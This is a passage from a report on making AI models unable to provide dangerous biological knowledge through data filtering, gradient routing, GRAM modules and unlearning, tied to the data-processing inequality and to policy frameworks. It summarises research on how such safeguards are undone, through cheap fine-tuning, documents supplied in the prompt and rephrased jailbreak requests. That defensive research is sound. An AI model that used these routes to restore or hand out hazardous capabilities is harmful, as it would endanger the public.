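The engineers who designed the RBMK reactor settled much of its behaviour when they chose graphite and water for its core. AI developers make comparable choices early, because a language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. They can leave dangerous text out of the training data, let the model learn from that text but confine what it learns to parts they can delete, or try to erase the knowledge after training. In published tests, the first two approaches have been harder to undo than the third, but none has required many resources to undo.

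### Filtering the training data

A filter has to process hundreds of millions of documents, so developers usually run a quick check on everything and a more careful one on whatever the first check flags. *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter of this kind. The team used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A program then searched every training document for those terms, and about 92 percent passed without further review. A classifier, which is a small model that sorts text into categories, could then check the rest and remove those it classified as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

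The team used this pipeline to train several models on 550 billion tokens each. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed only about 5 percent of the documents there.

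The researchers also trained a matched control model, which had the same design and was trained on the same number of tokens, but from data that still contained the dangerous material. Without this control, a low score on dangerous questions could simply mean that the filtered model was too small or had too little training to answer them.

The questions tested factual knowledge of topics such as virology and bioterrorism, and did not directly test whether a model could help someone cause harm. On the public version of the test, a model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on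 that version. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous questions.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has reported a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model they describe only as "medium" in size. Its accuracy on dangerous questions was 30.8 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for an unfiltered model. Since guessing would score 25 percent, the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third:

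(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33 percent

Filtering did not significantly lower scores for general knowledge, science, code or prose. But two-thirds of the measured dangerous knowledge remained, and the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model with much more of it.

### Mistakes in the filter

Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues compared, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model following written instructions, was the most accurate on their test documents. It was too expensive to run on all the data, so they tried adding it as a second step after a smaller classifier. A model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differed from the artificial ones they had used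 to test the classifiers. An assessor would therefore need to see the filter's effect on the trained model rather than rely on the classifier's accuracy.

Even a good filter can miss fewer dangerous documents only by flagging more harmless ones. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier can catch 98 percent of dangerous documents, but then only 44 percent of the documents it flags are dangerous. In a collection with 100,000 dangerous documents, it would flag about 223,000 documents, of which about 125,000 would be harmless, and miss 2,000 dangerous ones.

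Those 2,000 may matter. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that filtering fully removes an ability only if developers identify almost all the data behind it. They also argue that a model may work out dangerous information from harmless text.

Much of the waste arises because dangerous passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. One version left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

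The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training on unfiltered data with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models.

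After Rathi and Radford trained the placeholder version to refuse medical questions, it did so about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. This result counters the worry that a filtered model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognise a question it should refuse. However, the model with whole documents removed had trouble telling the two kinds of question apart and refused ordinary ones almost as often as medical ones.

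Filtering may work less well for weapons than these results suggest. Medicine is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary, so a filter may find medical text more easily than it would find a few dangerous paragraphs in a paper on vaccines.

Outsiders can rarely check the filters on commercial models. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies keep their pretraining secret because of competition and copyright risks. OpenAI has stated that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. But when a developer says it "filtered for safety", it may mean filters unrelated to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters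 for individual harms to the future.

### Two ways around a filter

Someone who has a filtered model's parameters can fine-tune it on the material that was filtered out. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

The longest attacks, on 305 million tokens, went well beyond those in earlier research but used only about 0.06 percent as many tokens as the model's training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat that amount as enough to restore the lost performance and estimate that one attack costs about $50. The *Deep Ignorance* team's four attacks together took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so one attack needed less than 10 processor-hours, at $5 each.

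Restoring a removed ability takes data and skill as well as computation. Maiwald and colleagues note that suitable text may not always be available and that some people could not carry out the fine-tuning. Filtering seems to have greatly increased the resources needed for recovery, but only relative to the very small amount needed without it.

An attacker may not need to change a filtered model to get around the filtering. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models on 1,000 questions written from summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. They had lost facts but could still use information they were given, so a claim that a filtered model lacks dangerous knowledge would have to exclude uses in which the model can search the web or consult documents.

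The team points out that anyone who can supply such a document, or let the model search for it, could also read it without the model's help. This is a good reply if the danger lies in a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can explain a difficult paper to someone who would not otherwise understand it.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

At each training step, the algorithm calculates a set of adjustments to the model's parameters, called the gradient. Any text can normally change any parameter, so what the model learns about a subject spreads through the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed letting developers choose which parameters each kind of text may change.

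Shilov and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, developed a version of this method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on English Wikipedia. It works as follows:

1. The developer reserves a small share of the parameters in each layer for biology.
2. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, it uses all its parameters to make predictions, but only the reserved ones change.
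3. When it trains on a sample of other articles, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. It trains on the remaining articles in the usual way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

This method's main advantage over filtering is that it still works when some labels are missing. Once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, unlabelled biology passages also mostly change those parameters.

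Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as it would have learned from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, equivalent to 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. However, the Wikipedia model needed about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

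### GRAM

A hospital laboratory may need a model that understands virology, but the public version should lack that knowledge. With data filtering, a developer has to train the two versions separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from one training run. Researchers at AE Studio, an American technology company, developed the method with Anthropic and called it GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

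GRAM adds a group of extra parameters, called a module, for each restricted subject. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The developer can keep or delete each module separately, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

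The separation is partial. Training on virology text always changed the virology module, but it also changed the general parameters about half the time. A developer can lower that proportion to isolate the subject better, but the model then learns the subject somewhat less well.

Roland and colleagues measured how well each version predicted text and expressed the result as the share of training an ordinary model needs to do equally well. In an early test on children's stories, they removed one topic by deleting its module. The model then predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model 61 percent of the way through training. For a model trained without those stories, the figure was 65 percent.

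Those figures may look high for an ability that is supposed to be gone, because predicting a story mostly takes general knowledge of English, which nobody wanted to remove. Roland and colleagues suspect this is also why the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, since more of a large model's improvement comes from knowledge of the subject. The measure is useful for comparing methods, but it can't show whether a model could help someone with a real task in virology.

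By this measure, GRAM performed about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It did better when half the training data had no labels. In that case, deleting a module left the model at 60 percent of ordinary training on the removed subjects, compared with 85 percent for filtering.

The evidence is limited for large models and large fine-tuning attacks. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and the largest GRAM model gave an unexpected result on the virology it was meant to keep, which they attribute to their settings. They also tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, but the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the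 ability.

The researchers also do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

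The protection GRAM gives also depends on what the developer does with the modules. Roland and colleagues found that switching a module back on fully restores the ability, so a company that keeps the virology module on its servers and switches it off for most users has something like the robot arm with a fast motor and a software speed limit. If the company deletes the module from a copy before releasing it, that copy is more like the arm with the weaker motor, because someone would have to retrain it to get the ability back. An assessor should credit the two arrangements differently, even though both models would score the same on a test.

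### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model that has the dangerous knowledge. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then uses them to train it further. One well-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal response to the unwanted text towards random values and is meant to leave its other responses unchanged. A related method called circuit breaking retrains the model so that its internal response to dangerous text no longer resembles the original.

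Both take much less compute than training a new model, and they can look very effective. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking lowered scores on multiple-choice questions slightly more than filtering did.

A model can fail a question either because it has lost the knowledge or because something prevents it from using knowledge it still has. Siddiqui and colleagues call the first removal and the second suppression. An ordinary test can't distinguish them, but researchers can by measuring how much text the model needs to relearn the subject. A model that has lost its knowledge of biology should need about as much text as one that never had it.

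Shilov and colleagues made this comparison with their Wikipedia models. They removed biology in four ways, then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model.

| How biology was removed | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
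| Deleting reserved parameters | 92 million tokens |

The unlearned model needed about a seventh as much text as the model with the strictest filter. Most of its knowledge had presumably survived.

*Deep Ignorance* provides more direct evidence that circuit breaking hides dangerous knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly brought the knowledge back, though that text was not about biological threats and could hardly have taught it to the model. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models. A company could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model for its own business.

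The method that lowers test scores more can even be the easier one to reverse. RMU made Rathi and Radford's models worse at predicting medical text than filtering did, yet the largest unlearned model recovered with a thirteenth of the text that the placeholder version needed. The model with whole documents removed needed only about one and a half times as much text as the unlearned one. How much more durable filtering is than unlearning therefore depends a lot on how thorough the filter is.

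Unlearning can still be useful as a second layer after filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reports that a filtered model could still answer dangerous questions from a summary in its prompt, and that adding circuit breaking prevented this. But no combination of defenses it tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied summary.

### Narrow models of DNA and proteins

Some models work only with biological sequences, such as Evo 2, which learned from DNA, and ESM3, a model of proteins. A model that handles viral sequences well could help someone design a dangerous virus, so the developers of both left some sequences out of the training data.

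Evo 2's training data contained more than 8.8 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, according to *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026). Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that researchers have since used Evo 2 to help design viruses that attack the bacterium *E. coli* and might one day help treat infections. The developers of ESM3 left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. That version became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but its predictions for other proteins changed little in quality.

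Filtering sequence data should be easier than filtering ordinary text. Public databases generally record which organism a sequence comes from, so a developer can exclude a whole group of viruses without using a classifier to check whether each entry is harmful.

Fine-tuning can partly undo the exclusions. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. This partly restored the abilities of concern, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes another set of tests, BioRiskEval, and concludes that filtered biological models may retain harmful knowledge that common techniques can recover.

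But Evo 2 has no matched control model. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well it would have handled these viruses without the exclusion. It is therefore impossible to say how much ability the exclusion removed, or what share of it fine-tuning restored.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, filled this gap for a different family of protein models, ESM-2. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8 percent of the entries.

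Filtering viral proteins out of the training data mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. One test measured how closely the models' rankings of mutations matched laboratory results, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed. For other proteins, it rose by almost the same amount without filtering (0.232) as with it (0.231).

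The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. At the largest size, filtering lowered the score by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. An assessor mainly worried about influenza would have little reason to count this filter as a safeguard, regardless of its average effect.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered models at predicting viral sequences. The table shows the computation this took and its cost at $4 per processor-hour. The figures for the smaller models are calculated at the same rate as those for the largest.

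| Parameters | Computation (billion billion operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $13 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The cost of restoring the ability rises with a model's size. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, though they may have to be very large. If the cost rose only in proportion to size, restoring the ability in a model with 300 billion parameters would take less than $8,000 of computation. This is a rough guess, because the cost could rise faster and nobody has run the experiment at that size.

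The estimates also don't account for cheaper attacks that Maiwald and colleagues did not try. They found that fine-tuning on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, closed 63 percent of the original gap in predicting viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training still did better.

The models relied on data from a virus family to become good at predicting that family's sequences, so Maiwald and colleagues also suggest restricting access to the most dangerous data. In the hierarchy of controls, a rule about who may download a sequence is an administrative control. It would also come late for existing sequences, because most of the relevant data is already public.

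## Does an AI inability rest on anything like a physical law?

Passive reactor cooling works partly because water flows downhill, and no operator or attacker can change that. Developers who filter dangerous text out of a model's training data might hope for an equally dependable safeguard, since a model cannot pass on information that never reached it. A theorem from information theory, the mathematics of signals and messages, supports part of this hope.

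### What processing cannot add

Processing data cannot increase the information the data carry about their source, a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the digits easier to read, but if the blur made a 3 and an 8 look exactly alike, sharpening cannot show which one was on the car.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to training. Let X be the knowledge in question, D the training data and Z the finished model. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures, in bits, how much the model reduces uncertainty about X. If training draws on nothing related to X except D, then:

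I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up the information that D and Z together carry about X, where the vertical bar means "given":

I(X;D) + I(X;Z | D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D | Z)

The model Z is built from the data D alone, so it adds no information about X for someone who already has the data, and I(X;Z | D) is zero. The chain rule then gives I(X;D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D | Z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;D). Randomness in training does not change this, because random numbers carry no information about X.

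Suppose a laboratory picks a six-digit code at random and keeps it out of the training data. A model of any size will then have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. If the data accidentally include a document with the first four digits, they carry about 13.3 of the code's 19.9 bits, and the chance rises to one in 100.

In one respect the data-processing inequality is firmer than a physical law, since it follows from the definition of information and no experiment could overturn it. The information theorist Thomas Cover likened such inequalities to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the useful energy in a closed system declines. Cover's version applies to systems that compute without an external memory. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) develops the comparison and proves the converse, that a system with access to an external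 memory must violate some data-processing inequality, so the guarantee lasts only while the system stays isolated.

### Limits set by the output

A system's output format can also limit how much information it reveals. A classifier that can only choose one of ten labels conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per answer. A 3,000-byte page of text can hold 24,000 bits, so the classifier would need more than 7,000 answers to convey the page, and could do so only if somebody had built it for that purpose.

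This limit holds whatever the classifier learned in training, but it helps only if the labels are harmless. A classifier that labels molecules toxic or non-toxic outputs only one bit per molecule, yet someone could use it to search thousands of candidates for toxic ones. A DNA model can output only four letters, but a sequence of a few thousand can encode a virus's genome. A general language model can write any text, so its output format rules out almost nothing.

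### Facts that follow from other facts

The data-processing inequality limits information, but a filter that removes every statement of a fact may leave the information in place. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence stating that Ann is Carl's grandmother, but keeps one stating that Ann is Bea's mother and another stating that Bea is Carl's mother. The remaining data still settle the question, so I(X;D) is as high as before, and the inequality allows the model to learn the answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) similarly criticises methods for removing knowledge from trained models for deleting individual facts while ignoring related facts that are "mutually inferable".

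It can be possible to derive far more from data than is explicitly written in them. The program AlphaZero learned chess using only the rules and games against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, by the measures of classical information theory, AlphaZero appears to have learned almost nothing, because its play follows from a short description of the rules and the training method. Yet it plays better than any human, and its parameters take up megabytes.

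Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power and so would see every consequence of the rules at once. A real computer has to work them out. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an alternative measure that allows for limited computing power, under which computation can "create" usable information.

Limited computing power can also protect a secret. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the result of a simple grid calculation after hiding some of the starting values. The model learned to narrow down the hidden values from their effects, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number hidden. Each hidden value doubles the number of possibilities, so 20 give about a million. Some dangerous knowledge might be out of reach for the same reason, but this protection weakens as computing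 power grows, unlike that of the six-digit code.

### How much do models infer in practice?

Treutlein and colleagues ran an early test in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). According to the summary in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), they fine-tuned language models on items that each gave a partial clue to some concept. For example, the clues might be the distances from an unnamed city to several known ones. The models could learn the concept and use it in new tasks even when no single item was enough to identify it.

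A model's size may affect what it can infer from its training. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers taught OpenAI's GPT-4o facts about fictitious chatbots, and it could then infer which chatbot had produced a set of examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such ability. Testing a filter on a small model may therefore overstate how well it would work on a larger one.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, ran a cleaner experiment by training chess models only on games in which nobody gives check. A check is an attack on the king that the player must answer immediately. When the models first encountered a check, they ranked the player's chosen reply first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games. Models with the full training did so in 68 to 71 percent.

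That comparison ignores illegal replies, so it doesn't show whether the models had learned that a player must answer a check. To test this, Marosi and Antal paired positions so that, of the same two moves, one was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. The largest model, with 163 million parameters, ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 78 percent of pairs, and the smallest did so in 65 percent. Models with full training scored 93 to 97 percent, while a model whose ranking didn't depend on the position would have scored zero. The models had learned much of the rule without examples of its use, presumably because players in every game avoid moving their kings into danger.

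Other gaps in training data have been harder to overcome. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models with up to 124 million parameters on sums whose questions used only the digits 1 to 9, then tested them on questions containing zero. The models failed, even though the symbol 0 had appeared in training answers such as 10. Models trained without a different digit did not have this problem. But tens or hundreds of examples with zero improved the models' scores substantially, and models first trained on English needed about half as many.

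Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to suppress well-known algorithms in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, then gave the models programming problems that called for those algorithms. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model recovered the algorithm without a hint in 128 attempts per model. Unlearning may leave some of the knowledge behind, so models that had never seen the algorithms might have done even worse.

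These failures are only modest reassurance about larger models. It may be more useful to distinguish between kinds of knowledge. The rule about check is compact and affects play throughout the game, so a model can infer it in many ways. The result of an unpublished experiment is more like the six-digit code, because a model may not be able to work it out from permitted facts. A filter should work best on this second kind of knowledge, but a single page may be enough to supply it again.

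### Putting the missing information back

Li and colleagues extend the inequality to training that uses an outside signal, S:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S | D)

The added term is the information that the signal S gives about X beyond the training data. The same reasoning applies when a finished model answers with outside help. S could then be a document in the prompt, web search results, further training text or the output of an unfiltered model. Each acts as external memory, which Buscemi's theorem assumes is absent.

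The easiest way to restore a missing ability is to give the model documents, which worked on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave their models step-by-step hints. Two of the three models then solved at least one problem for every algorithm, and the third did so for 80 percent of them. One model's success rate with Strassen's method for multiplying matrices rose from zero to 88 percent.

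The signal can be as simple as a pass or a fail. Li and colleagues note that many successful training methods generate candidate answers at random and keep those that pass an outside check. A model that started with no information about the six-digit code could eventually find it by guessing on a keypad that allows unlimited attempts. Similarly, someone with a laboratory could test a filtered model's suggestions and report which ones worked. Experiments are slow and expensive, which makes this approach harder but doesn't rule it out.

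Fine-tuning puts the information back into the model itself. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text filtered to contain 3 percent of the usual share of documents about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for a model trained on unfiltered text. When they restored the missing documents, the filtered model closed half of that gap with 2.1 percent as much text as the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

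Recovery also became easier as a model's general training progressed. In another 7-billion-parameter model, Marosi and Antal withheld training on countries' capitals, then restored it at six different points in the model's training. At the first three points, the model did not reach the target level. At the last three, it needed 15, 11 and 1.8 percent of the text required to learn the capitals from scratch.

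This can be consistent with the work on protein models, in which larger models took more computation to restore. Marosi and Antal instead measured the text used in restoration as a share of what a new model would need. A larger model uses more computation to process each word, so the total computation can rise even as the share of text falls. The length of the attack matters too. The Rust model's further training used 13 percent as many tokens as its original training, a far larger share than even the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used.

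### Useful knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge

A developer could try to prevent inference by removing related material as well. Marosi and Antal tested this in chess by withholding training on positions where the king was not in check but a careless move would expose it. This reduced the estimated contribution of the rest of the data to the missing skill by 63 percent. Removing positions at random reduced it by 19 or 33 percent, roughly in line with the share removed.

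The related material therefore mattered, but a chess model without it would also be worse at protecting its king in ordinary play. Biology has the same problem on a larger scale. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that vaccine development needs virology that could also help someone make a pathogen. They expect filtering to work poorly against a model that combines harmless facts into dangerous ones, and think controls on the deployed system would work better.

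Some researchers now count unlearning as successful only if the model also can't infer the removed information. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning as also preventing the model from reconstructing the information indirectly in that reasoning. This is a much harder goal than making the model fail a list of questions.

### Attackers adapt

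Unlike gravity, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a system. Suppose that one phrasing in 1,000 gets past a model's refusal training. Ordinary users would rarely come across one, but an attacker who tried 5,000 phrasings would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, if the attempts were independent. If she published it, others could use it, and the failure rate measured earlier among ordinary users would no longer be a good estimate of how often the training fails.

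Developers can train a model against simulated attacks, but Siddiqui and colleagues warn that the resulting protection is only as good as the simulated attacker. Even small changes to an attack's settings may defeat that protection.

If information is missing from a model, an attacker can't get it by rephrasing her request. She has to find it elsewhere, which takes time and skill. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that the added difficulty is worthwhile even if it would not stop an attacker with unlimited resources, because most realistic attackers have limited ones. That is a good argument for filtering, but by this argument the protection depends on attackers' limited resources rather than on anything like a physical law.

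### Passive cooling has conditions too

So far, this section has compared a law of physics with a whole safety claim about AI, which is unfair to AI. Physical laws don't make a reactor safe by themselves, as the explosion of the RBMK reactor at Chernobyl showed. Gravity always acts, but gravity-driven cooling also needs intact pipes, enough water, valves that open and, as the IAEA recognises, no sabotage.

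Like the safety claim for an inherently safer design, the claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability rests on a law plus a set of conditions. The law is the data-processing inequality, which always holds. The conditions are that the filter caught the dangerous text, that the permitted facts do not imply it, and that nobody supplies it later. The two claims differ in how well people can check their conditions and keep them in place.

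The conditions that an inability depends on are easier to maintain for some models than for others. A reactor's owner controls the site, employs guards and admits inspectors. A company that runs a model on its own servers has similar control, since it can decide which tools the model may use, refuse to fine-tune it on certain data and watch for misuse. If the company publishes the model's parameters, it loses all of this control, even though the model is the same.

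Checking the conditions is harder for any AI model than for a physical plant. An operator can read a water level from a gauge, but no instrument measures how much someone could infer about a weapon from a trillion words of text. Finzi and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much learnable structure a dataset contains, but the estimate does not indicate whether that structure is relevant to a particular task.

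Test scores can also mislead, because a model that scores close to zero may need very little training to gain the ability. Marosi and Antal trained a model on molecules written as text, but withheld training on the digit that marks where a ring of atoms closes. The model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.04 percent. After two steps of training with the digit restored, the probability was 36 percent.

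### A scale for AI inability

The IAEA grades passive systems from Category A to Category D by what they rely on. The scale below does something similar for AI, but it is this report's own proposal, not an established standard.

| Grade | Why the model fails at the dangerous task | Methods | What can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output path | The system cannot express a harmful answer | A classifier restricted to harmless labels | A new output layer, or a harmful use for the labels |
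| Information absent | The training data neither contained the knowledge nor implied it | Filtering out documents, replacing tokens with placeholders, leaving out viral sequences | Text that the filter missed, unexpected inference, documents, search tools, fine-tuning, another model |
| Component deleted | The developer removed the parameters that held the knowledge | Gradient routing, or GRAM with the module deleted | Documents, tools or fine-tuning, knowledge that spread to other parameters, a saved copy of the module |
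| Behaviour suppressed | The knowledge remains, but something blocks its use | Unlearning, refusal training, output filters, or GRAM with the module switched off | Rephrased requests, brief fine-tuning, a changed setting |

A method earns a grade only if it does what it is meant to do. A filter that misses a tenth of the dangerous documents has not made the information absent. Token filtering also fails to do this when it leaves medical words in the text and only skips training the model to predict them. The model still processes those words, and the words that follow may reveal what they meant, so the inequality offers little protection. Replacing the words with placeholders is better, but the surrounding text can still reveal them.

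The inequality does not directly support deleting a component either, because the dangerous text was part of the training data. The case for deletion rests on experiments, in which it held up about as well as filtering. The grades therefore describe what an inability depends on and do not rank reliability. The IAEA gives the same caution about its own categories.

Marosi and Antal's chess models provide the clearest evidence that an absent skill differs from a suppressed one. Models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much text to learn them as models from which the researchers had removed the skill. When training resumed without any such replies, models that had unlearned the skill by one common method recovered most of it within 12 steps, while the others hardly changed. The difference was smaller for English grammar, where the never-trained models needed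 0.8 to 2.7 times as much text, but the removal methods had also suppressed that skill less to begin with.

Developers often combine methods, and the grade then depends on which inability they claim. The IAEA puts a system in one of its higher categories only if every part needed for safety is passive. Likewise, a filtered model with circuit breaking may get "information absent" for the claim that it cannot recall dangerous facts. But only the circuit breaking supports the claim that it cannot use a dangerous document in its prompt, so that claim gets "behaviour suppressed".

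The analogy with reactors fails in several places. The IAEA classifies devices by what they need from outside to work, whereas an AI inability usually fails because somebody adds something. Reactor designers can protect a device by giving it everything it needs, but an AI developer has to keep things away from the model, including things that most users legitimately want, such as web search.

An engineer can classify a cooling system from its drawings, but someone assessing an AI model needs the training data or a relearning experiment to tell whether the model lacks dangerous information or its behaviour has only been suppressed.

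Damage can also spread further with a model than with a plant. A saboteur who drains one plant's water tank leaves the tanks at other plants full, but someone who restores a dangerous ability to a published model can upload the result, and everyone who downloads it gets the ability without repeating the work.

Finally, an inability created by filtering can change with further training, whereas better reactor engineering does not make a tank of water easier to drain. Marosi and Antal found that with more general training, a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one, but the share of the original text it needs to catch up shrinks. A grade given to one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, even if the developer uses the same filter on the same data.

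## How is designed inability treated in AI policy today?

When AI policy documents relax requirements, they mostly do so for models that test as weak, or as no more dangerous than a model already on the market. A developer may list data filtering among its safeguards, but filtering rarely exempts the developer from other requirements. When OpenAI prepared to publish a model trained on partly filtered data in August 2025, it still trained a copy to be as dangerous as OpenAI could make it before deciding on the release.

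### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted a policy that smaller developers can adapt. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer may treat its models as safe from causing a catastrophe if they meet three conditions:

1. They score below set marks on tests of general ability, which places them behind the leading models of early 2024.
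2. They score well below human experts and those leading models on cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
3. The developer has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences.

While all three hold, the developer only has to keep running the low-effort tests and sharing the results. If any of the three fails, it must evaluate its models much more thoroughly and adopt safeguards to match what it finds.

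The third condition concerns how the developer built the model, but developers get credit for not adding something rather than for removing something. METR uses a typical large language model as the point of comparison, and such a model's training data normally include plenty of virology from the web.

A small general model trained on ordinary web text would meet all three conditions. The same model would fail the third condition if its developer also trained it on DNA sequences, even if its test scores didn't change. A model as capable as the best of early 2024 would fail the first condition even if its developer removed all virology from the training data, so that developer would have the same duties as one that removed nothing.

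The third company might get some credit at the next stage, where the developer tests for a dangerous ability unless it already has "strong reason" to think the model lacks it. A thorough filter could conceivably be such a reason, but METR describes only two kinds of evidence. A developer can show that the model fails a task that anyone with the ability could do, even after fine-tuning, careful prompting and access to tools. Or it can compare the model's general abilities with those of a model somebody has already tested. The comparison would not help the third company, because its model is weaker in one subject than its general abilities would suggest.

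An outside organisation and an internal committee then decide which abilities the developer has ruled out. The developer repeats the process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective computation. Repeating it seems wise for a filtered model, given the evidence that missing knowledge can become easier to restore as general training progresses.

### The EU Code of Practice

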